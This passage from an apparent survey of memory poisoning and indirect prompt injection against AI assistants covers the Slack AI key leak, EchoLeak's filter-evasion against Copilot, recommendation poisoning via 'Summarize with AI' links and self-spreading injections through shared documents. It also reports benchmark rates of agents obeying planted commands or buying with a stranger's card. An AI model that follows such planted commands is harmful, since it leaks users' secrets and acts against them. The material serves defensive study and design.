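In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues put the average rate of forbidden help at 3.9% without memory and 18.2–24.6% with it. Averaging their published results by model gives 3.1% and 19.4–23.1%. Either way, the rate rises roughly five- to sevenfold. The rise is most striking for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, which gave no forbidden help without memory.

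Zhang and colleagues compared requests with a remembered background to requests with no background, but not to requests that state the same background directly. A model might be just as lenient with those, so the study doesn't show what memory itself contributes. Even then, memory would help the attacker, who would have to tell the story only once, and a monitor that checks only the current conversation might not detect the preparation.

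The researchers also wrote the background directly into OpenClaw's memory files. Those results show how the agent used the memories, but not whether it would have saved them from a conversation. The other three systems saved their memories themselves.

A saved background can also be true, in which case it is often a good reason to help. A nurse who asks about dangerous doses probably needs the answer for work, and an assistant that ignored everything it knew about her would be less useful without being much safer. But the assistant usually has only the user's word that the background is true. In a shared memory, the information might come from someone else, so a colleague's mention of hospital work could make another user's request look legitimate. Zhang and colleagues tested only users with their own memories, so how often this would happen is unknown.

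## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Most of the planted text described so far makes a claim, for instance that a restaurant is popular or that a supplier has passed a quality check, and the attack works if the model treats the claim as true. Indirect prompt injection instead plants a command that the attacker wants the model to follow.

A defence against commands in retrieved text may not work against false claims, and vice versa. If the retailer's support assistant ignored all commands in tickets, it would never follow one to give out a fraudster's telephone number, but it might still repeat the false 90-day returns limit, because it is meant to use the information in tickets. Checking every claim against the manual would catch the false limit, but the assistant might still follow the command, which contains no claim to check.

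Some retrieved sentences can be read as either information or instructions. For example, "Customers should ring this number first" could be a description of a shop's procedure or an instruction to the assistant about what to say, and a filter that looks only for commands may miss it.

### Why models confuse data with commands

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer, a well-written program sends the database the query and the customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as data even if it contains a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, because the operator's rules, the question and the retrieved tickets reach it as one run of text.

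Chat systems add markers that show where each part of the prompt begins, and models learn in training to give the parts different weight. But this weighting is only learned, and nothing in the network prevents words in a ticket from influencing the answer in the same way as the operator's rules.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They pointed out that when an application fetches text from elsewhere, a stranger can put commands for the model in that text, and they compared processing it to running a stranger's program. In one example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, when reading a web page for a user, could follow instructions on the page that the user couldn't see. They demonstrated working attacks but did not estimate how often such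 attacks succeed. They also predicted that an injected command could copy itself into an assistant's memory or spread through email, and later researchers have tested versions of both ideas.

### From a public channel to a private key

A case from August 2024 shows how little access an attacker may need. Slack AI answers employees' questions by searching their company's messages, both in the private channels they belong to and in every public channel in the workspace, including those they have never joined. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how PromptArmor, a security company, used this to get at a private message.

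In the demonstration, a user had saved an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, an ordinary member of the workspace, created a public channel and posted a message instructing the assistant to answer questions about the key with an error message and a link, and to include the key in the link's address. When the user asked for the key, the search retrieved both the key and the attacker's message, and the assistant followed the attacker's instructions. Clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker's server.

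The attacker could not read the private channel. The search followed its access rules, since the user was allowed to read both messages. The harm came from putting both messages in the same context. The answer cited only the user's own message, so nothing in it pointed to the attacker. In a second demonstration, which used a fake login link, the assistant did cite the attacker's post, so citations are an unreliable way to trace such attacks.

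Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that members are supposed to be able to search public channels. The second point explains why the assistant could read the post, but PromptArmor had complained that the assistant followed the instructions in it. SC Media reported that Slack then patched the problem.

An outsider could do something similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads an employee's email and files, until Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025. Aim Security discovered the attack that January, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses it. The attacker only had to send the employee an email. Its instructions looked like a normal request to the recipient, and Microsoft's injection detector missed them. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, it put sensitive details from the employee's context into the address of an image. The employee's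 software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details out.

The attack also had to get past a filter that removed outside links, so it used a form of link that the filter didn't recognise. Another rule blocked images from unapproved websites, so the attack used a Microsoft service that the rule allowed. The employee didn't need to click on anything. The details could come from any internal file or message that Copilot had retrieved.

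*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

### Advertising in "Summarize with AI" links

Businesses have tried to plant commands too. Many websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies add instructions to this request for the assistant to remember them as a trusted source or to recommend them first. If the assistant saves such an instruction to its memory for that visitor, it may favour the company in later conversations. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

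Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct requests of this kind ("over 50" in their summary) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses. Free tools make such buttons easy to add. The researchers counted only links in email, so their total doesn't measure how common the buttons are on the web.

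These are attempts, and Microsoft did not measure their effects. A link can change a recommendation only if a person clicks it, the assistant saves the instruction, and the saved entry influences a later answer. Microsoft gave no rate for any of these steps. It showed an assistant saving a fictional website as a trusted source, but said that results vary between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

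Defences that treat retrieved text as untrusted don't cover these links, because the command arrives in the user's own message, which the assistant is supposed to obey, rather than in a page that the assistant fetches. Once saved, the command may also look like an ordinary preference. An assistant could reduce the risk by asking the user before it saves anything from a request that a link filled in.

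### Commands that act in a later session

Two benchmarks from 2026 measured what Microsoft could not observe, though in test agents rather than people's real assistants. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CarryoverBench, a set of 101 attacks on a personal assistant in 12 everyday settings such as banking, email and travel booking. The attacker plants a command once in something the agent reads and does nothing more.

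In 35 of the attacks, the attacker wants the agent to obey immediately. In 36, the attacker wants it to save an instruction in a memory file, which the system loads at the start of every session. In the other 30, the attacker wants it to add an entry to a list of standing tasks. A timer prompts the agent to carry out these tasks, every 30 minutes by default, without a user present. For both kinds of delayed attack, the researchers ran five new sessions and checked whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending data to an outside address.

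The table gives percentages of all attacks of each kind. The arrows run from the first later session to the fifth.

| Model | Obeyed at once | Task list: saved | Task list: acted on | Memory: saved | Memory: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 → 3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 → 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 → 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 → 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 → 50.0 | 47.2 | 30.6 → 36.1 |
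| GLM-5 | 34.3 | 40.0 | 36.7 → 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 → 11.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.1 | 93.3 | 76.7 → 70.0 | 66.7 | 44.4 → 41.7 |

GPT-5.4 rarely saved a planted command (one task out of 30 and three memories out of 36), but it usually acted on the ones it saved. GLM-5 was more cautious with its memory. It often asked the user to confirm before contacting an unfamiliar address, and it didn't go ahead without an answer.

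The test conditions help explain why the attacks showed no clear decline over five sessions. The saved file stayed the same, and for the memory attacks the researchers sent the same follow-up request each time, on a topic that matched the planted entry. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the memory results as an upper limit for real use, where most requests would be about something else. The test system also required the agent to apply saved preferences as standing instructions without asking for confirmation, so an agent that acted on a planted preference was also following its operator. In a second agent system, Hermes, the memory attacks succeeded 3–28% of the time for four of the models, compared with 8–53% in the first.

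The other benchmark compares commands with false statements. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,896 cases of what they call a Sleeper Attack, in which the agent reads planted text during one request and the harm is meant to follow during a later one. The cases include a baseline in which the harm happens immediately. The planted text can survive in the conversation history, in memory or in a "skill", a saved procedure that the agent reuses.

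Some of the planted texts are commands. Others are commands that first make the agent ask the user for a missing detail, such as the name of a private code repository. The rest are false facts. In one case the agent saved a false product number, and when the user later asked it to delete a discontinued product, it deleted the wrong one. These are the average success rates across the seven models:

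| Planted text | Same request | History | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Command that asks for details | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Li and colleagues report overall rates of 26.8% for plain commands and 45.6% for false facts, but those averages include the same-request baseline. The three delayed conditions alone average 32.9% and 56.1%, respectively.

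A model that doesn't follow a command immediately may still follow it later. GPT-5.4 followed 3.7% of plain commands within the same request but 35.2% when they passed through its memory. An attack that fails at first can also succeed later. Of the plain commands that Qwen3.5-Plus saved in memory, 41.0% worked in the original test, and a total of 85.6% had worked after another try in a new session.

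False facts may succeed more often because the agent doesn't have to do anything unusual. The user did ask for a deletion, and only the target is wrong. But the type of harm may also explain part of the gap, since about half of the false-fact cases involve compromised accounts or systems, compared with a fifth of the plain commands. Another limitation is that a language model simulated the agents' tools. When Li and colleagues instead used working tools in the coding agent OpenCode, with 150 cases for each of two models, about 40% of attacks succeeded overall. False facts again succeeded more often than plain commands, at 60% versus 46% for one model and 74% versus 18% for the other.

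### Commands that spread through shared documents

A delayed command can reach other people even when every assistant has a private memory, because assistants also write documents that their users share. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests this in 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant that never communicates directly with the others. One document contains a planted message and an instruction to send an outside service any document the assistant writes. The service inserts a new copy of the attack, and the process can repeat if a colleague's assistant reads the altered document.

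On average, the attacker's message ended up in the memories of 38% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% of those running Kimi K2.6, 85% of those running GPT-OSS-120B and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In larger groups of 30 people that started with three planted documents, it reached 60–80% of the Luna assistants.

Lack of exposure limited the spread more than resistance did. Clean assistants adopted the message 69–100% of the time, depending on the model, when they read a document that carried it. But only 18–55% of the documents they read carried it, because infected assistants often left it out of what they wrote.

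The researchers adapted the attack to each model, which took over 4,000 trial runs for Luna. For Grok 4.6 they stopped after 571 because of the cost, and they warn that failing to find an attack within a budget doesn't prove a model is immune. This version of the attack also works only if the assistant can send files to an unknown service. The test system, OpenClaw, allows that by default, but an operator would block the attack by permitting only approved addresses.

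### Marking retrieved text as data

The simplest defence is to put markers around outside text and tell the model not to follow commands between them. Reddy and Gujral recommend this for Copilot. Microsoft uses a related technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

Xu and colleagues tested markers around the memory file and task list. With the markers in place, the share of delayed attacks that succeeded fell from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen3-235B, from 24.2% to 12.1% for GLM-5 and from 16.7% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Almost all of the improvement came from agents saving fewer commands. Agents that saved a command mostly acted on it as often as before. Claude saved two of the 66 commands when the markers were used, and both attacks succeeded.

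Marking retrieved text does not guarantee that a model will ignore instructions hidden in it, because the markers and the warning are text in the same input as the attack, and how much weight they get depends on the model's training. Marking has little downside, though, since the agents in this test completed slightly more of their normal tasks with the markers than without them.

A general warning in the operator's instructions had less predictable effects. It stopped every delayed attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered the model's score on normal tasks by 9.3 points. On Qwen3-235B, it raised the success rate of the memory attacks from 52.8% to 72.2%. The researchers also told the agents that they could inspect their saved files and delete suspicious entries, but none of them deleted or changed one.

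The stricter alternative is to exclude outside text from the context. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some situations. That creates a boundary, but Copilot then misses relevant information in those messages.

None of this labelling stops a false statement from misleading the model. Markers are meant to make the model treat a ticket as information, but the 90-day claim is harmful even when the model treats it that way.

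### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to treat instructions differently depending on their source. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy gives the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and both priority over commands in retrieved text. The research methods StruQ and SecAlign put the instruction and the data in separate marked sections and train the model to ignore commands in the data. StruQ trains the model on examples that contain injected commands, with responses that ignore them. SecAlign trains the model to prefer a response that ignores the injected command over one that obeys it.

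The model still reads everything as one sequence, so training makes it less likely to obey hidden instructions but doesn't rule it out. Most of the burden falls on the developer, who has to train each new model and keep finding new attacks to train it on. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one way to automate that search by training a model to attack OpenAI's other models, so that the company can fix the weaknesses it finds. If a model becomes too strict, it may also ignore instructions in a document that the user has asked it to follow, such as the steps in an attached installation guide.

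Ranking instructions doesn't help with a false returns limit either. The 90-day ticket contains no instruction, so it doesn't conflict with any of the operator's rules about whom to obey.

Published defences that looked strong against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed when researchers adapted their attacks to them.

### How often current models obey

The most recent models resist injected commands far better than the older models tested in many of the experiments above. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, its own safety report on the model. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts,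 attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best-scoring model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker with results for newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An operator's choice of model can therefore greatly affect the risk. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings.

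The number of attempts matters because a customer can file many tickets. VentureBeat reports that in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In another coding test, single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The newer model probably hadn't become worse at coding securely, since that test used an attacker that adapts to the model, and a stronger attacker can also raise the success rate.

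Developers' own tests are just as hard to compare. OpenAI reported average success rates of 2.94–3.77% for indirect attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The 3.77% rate was for Sol, but attackers beat the same version 20.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, where they had 15 attempts. TechRepublic also notes that such percentages describe attacks in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach.

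An agent that blocks every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario were one independent trial and the true success rate were 2%, there would still be about a 7% chance that no attack succeeded. The article also notes that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

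All these tests count the commands that a model obeyed, so a model could score 0% on every one and still tell customers that they have 90 days.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Because models sometimes obey planted commands, some systems restrict what the model can do. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* acknowledges that no detector catches every injection. Gemini is therefore also designed to ask the user before taking high-impact actions, and ordinary software outside the model enforces fixed rules about which web addresses it may open or send information to. An address rule like this could have blocked the last step of the Slack and Copilot attacks if it covered every route by which data could leave. Copilot already had such a rule, but the attackers found an approved service that would relay the data.

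CaMeL, a research design, goes further and prevents retrieved text from choosing actions. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the retrieved text but can't use tools and can only return values for the program to use. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks it against rules before every action. FIDES, a Microsoft system that PYMNTS mentions, also controls where information may flow.

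Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant to refund a machine he bought 60 days ago. The planning model writes a program that finds his order, looks up the time limit for returns, compares the dates and pays the refund if he is within the limit. The second model extracts the limit from the retrieved tickets as a number. If one of the tickets contains a command to refund a different customer, the command has no effect, because the program has no such step and the second model cannot add one.

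This is a much stronger guarantee than marking or training can give, because it doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack. It holds only if the software and its rules are correct, and it covers actions, not the wording of a summary that the second model writes. A plan written in advance can't easily handle tasks such as "read this email and do what it asks", where the next step depends on the untrusted text. The operator also has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work or keep interrupting the user for approval.

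A false statement can still enter the program as a value. If a ticket gives the returns limit as 90 days, the second model may return 90, and the program will pay a refund that the shop doesn't owe, even though the planning model chose every step. The operator could add a rule that the limit must come from the manual, which would stop this attack as long as customers can't edit the manual.

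## Limiting who can write to whose context

Keeping customers from editing the manual is one example of isolation, which uses ordinary software outside the model to control whose text can reach which readers and influence which actions. If the database never returns a stranger's ticket, the protection doesn't depend on how the model would have responded to it.

Lin and colleagues write the goal for agent memories as a condition on the search. Every entry m has a scope, the set of people who may currently receive it. For any question q from a person π, the search R over the memory M must satisfy

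R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)},

so every entry it returns has the person asking in its scope. The condition holds whatever the question says. PoisonedRAG and MINJA both get text into a context by making it resemble the victim's question, and under this rule resemblance no longer helps an attacker whose entries are outside the victim's scope.

### Partitions, filters and final checks

An operator can enforce the condition before, during or after the search. Partitioning gives each user, or each customer company, a separate store, and the system opens only the store for the person asking. An ownership filter keeps everyone's entries in one store but labels each with its owner, and the search skips entries labeled with a different owner. An ownership check on the results lets the search cover everything, then removes other people's entries before the model receives them.

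MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, compared these measures using synthetic users. According to Lin and colleagues, the leaks came from a pooled search that returned other users' entries, and any one of the three measures could block them. The researchers were studying disclosure, but keeping an entry out of a reader's context also stops it from influencing the answer by that path.

*Whose Credential Is It?*, a study of 763 pooled logins by So and colleagues, shows the weakness of relying on a final check. For 79.5% of the apps that a task needed, every login the search returned belonged to someone else. A final check would have removed them all, leaving the agent without a login even if the user's own was further down the ranking. A filter applied during the search would have found that login. The final check is therefore more useful as a backup for a filter than as a replacement.

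So and colleagues also tested 54 combinations of note wording, query, search method and number of results. Depending on the combination, the search returned another user's login for between 28.9% and 99.6% of the required apps. Only partitioning the store by user removed the exposure completely, so tuning the search cannot replace a rule about ownership.

### Where enforcement fails

Such rules work only on the access routes where the software enforces them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a functioning memory service that divides a customer's agents into groups called fleets. An agent was supposed to need trust level 2 to read another fleet's entries, but the service returned an entry to a level 1 agent that requested it by its identifier. The service had the agent's identity, but on that route it checked only that the agent belonged to the right customer.

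After a fix, the service refused all 36 such requests from level 1 agents and allowed all 36 from level 2 agents. The search route had a different fault. It returned entries from the wrong fleet in about 44% of attempts and missed about a seventh of the entries it should have found.

A default setting can also remove the boundary between users. OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in the chat memory of Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications. The toolkit supplied a default conversation identifier, and unless a developer replaced it, one user's data could reach another. The flaw's severity rating is 7.5 out of 10.

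Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, moved the check out of the individual agents and into the software that runs them, so that no agent could skip it. If an entry's sharing setting is missing or unreadable, the software treats the entry as private. In 450 trials with every entry set to private, no agent saw another agent's entries. (With no failures in 450 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.)

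The guarantee depends on identifying the user correctly. During development, the system sometimes used an agent's identifier in place of the user's, which mixed up users when several trials ran at once. The final version first checks for an identifier attached to the request. If there is none, it uses the most recently registered session, which on a busy system could belong to someone else. Refusing requests that have no identifier would be safer and would match how the system handles missing sharing settings.

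### Permission to read and power to influence

Most access rules protect secrets, so they limit who may read a text. Rules against manipulation must also limit whose text may affect an answer, and the two kinds of rule can conflict. A post in a public Slack channel contains no secret, so an ordinary access rule lets every employee's assistant retrieve it. One member can therefore easily use a public post to influence everyone else, and the Slack AI attack relied on such a post.

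Summaries cause trouble for both kinds of rule. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent writes useful methods into a shared "playbook", including one member's preferred settings for crystallography experiments. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals her unpublished project, even if her original conversations were private. A mistaken setting would spread the same way. Lin and colleagues therefore require a separate check on summaries, covering every entry that went into them.

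### Sharing under changing permissions

Complete separation would also keep the useful settings from her colleagues. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise with two tiers. Private entries are visible only to the user whose conversation produced them, while other people with the right permissions can use shared entries.

The system records which users may use which agents, and which agents may use which resources, such as databases. Each entry m carries a permanent record of when the system created it, whose conversation it came from, which agents contributed, A(m), and which resources they used, R(m). When agent a serves user u at time t, it may draw on the entry only if

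A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t).

The user must be allowed to use every agent that contributed to the entry, and the current agent must be allowed to use every resource used to produce it. Suppose the retailer has a billing agent that reads the payments database, and one employee's question produces a shared entry about failed refunds. A colleague who may also use the billing agent can benefit from the entry. If she moves to the warehouse and loses that permission, the condition fails the next time she asks, so nobody has to find or edit the entry to block her access.

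Rezazadeh and colleagues tested full sharing with five simulated users asking questions about 609 news articles. When half the questions overlapped between users, sharing reduced calls to the document collections by up to 61% compared with separate memories, and average accuracy stayed above 90%. In another test, they gradually gave five users access to five scientific collections and then withdrew it. Accuracy rose and fell with the permissions, and the users reached only the collections they were allowed to use.

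These tests involved few users and no attacker. The system uses GPT-4o to remove sensitive details before it stores an entry, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may break the policy. More importantly for influence, the condition ignores who contributed the entry, although the system records this, so a false entry from a colleague with the same permissions passes as easily as a true one.

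Tests of permission changes also need to cover more than the search. Lin and colleagues propose testing a project assistant on three versions of the same history, in which a collaborator keeps access to a restricted configuration, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. After the collaborator loses access, the assistant might keep using the configuration saved in its notes. After access is restored, it might keep refusing the collaborator because its memory still contains the earlier refusal.

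### Labels that limit trust

Provenance labels let a system use text from an outsider without giving it the same authority as the manual. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that labels text by the channel through which it arrived. Text from users and system settings counts as internal, and text from web pages, tools or other agents counts as untrusted. Whoever adds an entry can give it a lower trust level than their own but never a higher one. The label is easy to assign because the software doesn't have to judge whether the text is true, but for the same reason the label doesn't establish that it is.

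Labels are easily lost when a model summarizes what an agent has seen. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page recommending a workflow. The model that writes the agent's memories then records the workflow as the user's habit. The memory contains no suspicious wording for a filter to find, but the page's advice now seems to come from the user.

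Their "non-amplification firewall" prevents this promotion with a simple rule. For each claim q in a stored memory,

authority(q) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support q.

From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown source, outside text, trusted tool, user history, explicit user confirmation, and system. If a trusted tool reads a web page, its output gets only the level of outside text. The software stores each memory's level separately from its wording, so adding "the user approved this" to a memory doesn't change its level.

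Before the agent acts, the firewall finds the memories that support the details of the action, such as the account or recipient. If several memories could match, it uses the least trusted. Outside text is enough for looking something up, but opening pages or moving around a site requires support from the user's history. Purchases, password changes and anything else that alters the outside world require a recorded confirmation for the same target.

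Suppose the retailer's system summarises common returns questions as "30 days for most products, 90 days for coffee machines". The first limit came from the manual and the second from the March ticket, so they have different authority. The assistant could mention both limits, but it couldn't pay a refund based on the second without approval.

Taken literally, the rule also lowers the authority of a true claim if the system merges it with a customer's restatement. A customer could use this to trigger unnecessary confirmation requests, but not to get a refund.

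In one test, Xu and colleagues used 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, 93% of the attacks succeeded without a defence. A content filter lowered this to 20% but blocked half the legitimate actions. On a second set of attacks with less obvious wording, the filter stopped no more attacks than having no defence. The firewall blocked every attack in both sets and allowed every legitimate action.

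Every legitimate action in the test came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did, so a gate that requires confirmation should separate them perfectly if it works as designed. The comparisons with partial versions are more informative than the perfect score, because they show that labels and enforcement are each of little use without the other. When the researchers wrote the source into the memory's text but left out the gate, 97–100% of attacks succeeded with two smaller models writing the memories. A gate without reliable labels blocked all the attacks, but also all 12 legitimate actions.

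Errors in the labels can block legitimate actions or let attacks through. When 20% of the source labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through. With 10% of confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers marked 10% of risky actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. They say their tests don't fully cover memories shared by several customers, or a series of low-risk actions that together cause serious harm.

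### Rules for the retailer's assistant

The retailer could combine these measures by setting separate rules for each of its three collections:

| Collection | Who writes it | Whose answers may use it | What it may influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals | Named staff, with a second person approving changes | All customers and staff | Any answer, and the limits that the refund software applies |
| Staff notes | Support staff | Staff, and the customer whose order a note concerns | Answers about that order, and an exception once a manager confirms it |
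| Tickets | Customers | The customer who wrote the ticket, and staff | Troubleshooting and requests for help, but no refund or policy |

Under these rules, when another customer asks in June about returns, the assistant can't retrieve the March ticket and finds only the manual's 30-day return period. If the employee who made the March exception had recorded it in a staff note, the note would apply only to that order.

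The last column still matters when the right person receives the text. If the customer who wrote the March ticket buys another machine, the assistant may retrieve her old ticket and tell her she has 90 days. That answer would be wrong, but the refund software would still apply the manual's limit. An employee searching all the tickets could also see the 90-day claim, but a label marking it as a customer's statement would help him recognise that it isn't policy.

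The drawback for the retailer is that a customer who finds that a loose seal causes the leak can no longer help the next customer directly. Staff would have to check the fix and add it to the manual, or the information would stay in the ticket.

### Leaving the decision to the model

An operator might prefer to keep one pooled store and tell the model whose information it may use. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for accidental leaks in agent systems with several users. They labelled each piece of information by whether it was appropriate for the task and which users were entitled to it, then looked for leaks in final answers, shared memory and messages between agents. Better system design helped, but even leading models did not reliably withhold inappropriate information or restrict information to authorised users. The benchmark doesn't measure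 manipulation, but a model that can't tell who should receive an entry can't be relied on to decide whose entries should affect an answer.

To measure how much a label's wording matters, So and colleagues took the stress test that replaced the user's login with a stranger's and varied only how the memory described that login. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which each model acted in the stranger's account.

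| How the memory presents the login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Record, owner in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| The same, with a warning | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Note about a past session, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
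| The same note, owner named in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tag at the end of the line stopped Grok completely but made almost no difference to Sonnet or gpt-oss. Naming the owner within the sentence worked for every model, but each model then completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory contained only correct logins. An operator who relied on tags would have to test them again with every new model.

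The agents seldom noticed afterwards that they were in the wrong account. In an earlier round of tests, DeepSeek checked whose profile it was in after 12 of 98 logins to someone else's account, and Sonnet after 5 of 116. In one run, DeepSeek ignored an owner tag, bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine of the benchmark's checks.

The missing login also contributed to the misuse. When So and colleagues added the user's own login next to the other one, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Sonnet. Writing the wrong owner's name into the note brought much of the misuse back, so the name has to come from an authenticated session. They treat clear wording as a second layer behind access control, and their results support that order, because even the best wording leaves the final decision to the model.

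### What users lose without sharing

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* provides the best measure of what isolation costs. The researchers compared the ShareMem system, which shares procedures but not preferences, with a version in which users also kept their procedures to themselves. These are the scores out of 100 for one of the four models, Qwen 3.6-27B:

| Test | No memory | Own memory only | Shared procedures, own preferences | Everything shared |
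|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (Mind2Web) | 36.9 | 43.1 | 47.2 | Not tested |
| Everyday services (VitaBench 2.0) | 7.0 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| Coding (MemoryCode) | 2.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 67.4 |

Sharing procedures between users added 2.35–4.10 points in web navigation, 1.25–2.46 in everyday services and 0.16–2.91 in coding across the four models. In everyday services and coding, most of the benefit of memory came from the user's own records, which isolation preserves. For Qwen, sharing provided about a tenth of the total gain in everyday services but 40% in web navigation. The web test excluded each user's own experience of the site, so it measures how much sharing helps someone new to a task. The researchers also found that sharing helps most when a user has little relevant experience.

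Sharing everything was worse on average than sharing only procedures in both tests that compared them. With Gemma 4-26B, sharing everything lowered the coding score from 56.2 with separate memories to 50.1. Keeping preferences private therefore did not lower average performance in these tests, and it often helped.

Isolating procedures means losing the benefit of sharing them, but that benefit is small enough that a few bad entries could outweigh it. If sharing adds three successful tasks per hundred, it does more harm than good once shared entries spoil more than three, and possibly sooner, because a wrong refund or a purchase from the wrong account may be worse than an unfinished task. None of the contributors in these tests was trying to cause harm, so the gains are what an operator could expect from honest users.

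### Bad text that isolation lets through

Isolation can't help when the contributor is authorised. If an employee types 90 instead of 30 into the manual, the assistant may give every customer the wrong limit, and the refund software will apply it. The retailer's rules let fewer people cause this error, but they also give those people's mistakes more authority. Lum and Zhang likewise say that their system guarantees who can see an entry, but not that the entry is correct. Separating users also doesn't stop an honest record from misleading its owner, as the analyst's rounding rule could.

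Users can also bring outside text into their own context by asking for it. If a customer asks an assistant to read a product page, every ownership rule should let the page through because he requested it. The Copilot attack similarly used an email that its recipient was entitled to read. A provenance label can mark such text as external, and tool restrictions can stop it from triggering a payment. But if the page falsely says that the shop accepts returns for 90 days, the assistant can still repeat the claim, because the firewall's rules allow outside text to be used for lookups.

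## Screening entries before storage and removing them later

Isolation rules depend on who wrote a text and who may receive it, while validation examines the text itself, either before the system stores it or before an answer relies on it. Checking before storage stops rejected entries from misleading anyone, but the check must happen before anyone has asked the question the text will help answer.

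### What a check can go on when text arrives

Operators can combine several kinds of check, and each works from different information:

| Check | What it has to go on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The text, and what the reviewer knows about the subject | Which questions will retrieve the entry, and which other entries will appear beside it |
| Automatic classifier | Wording that resembles known attacks | Whether a plainly worded statement is true |
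| Rewriting | Wording it can shorten or neutralise | Which details will affect later answers |
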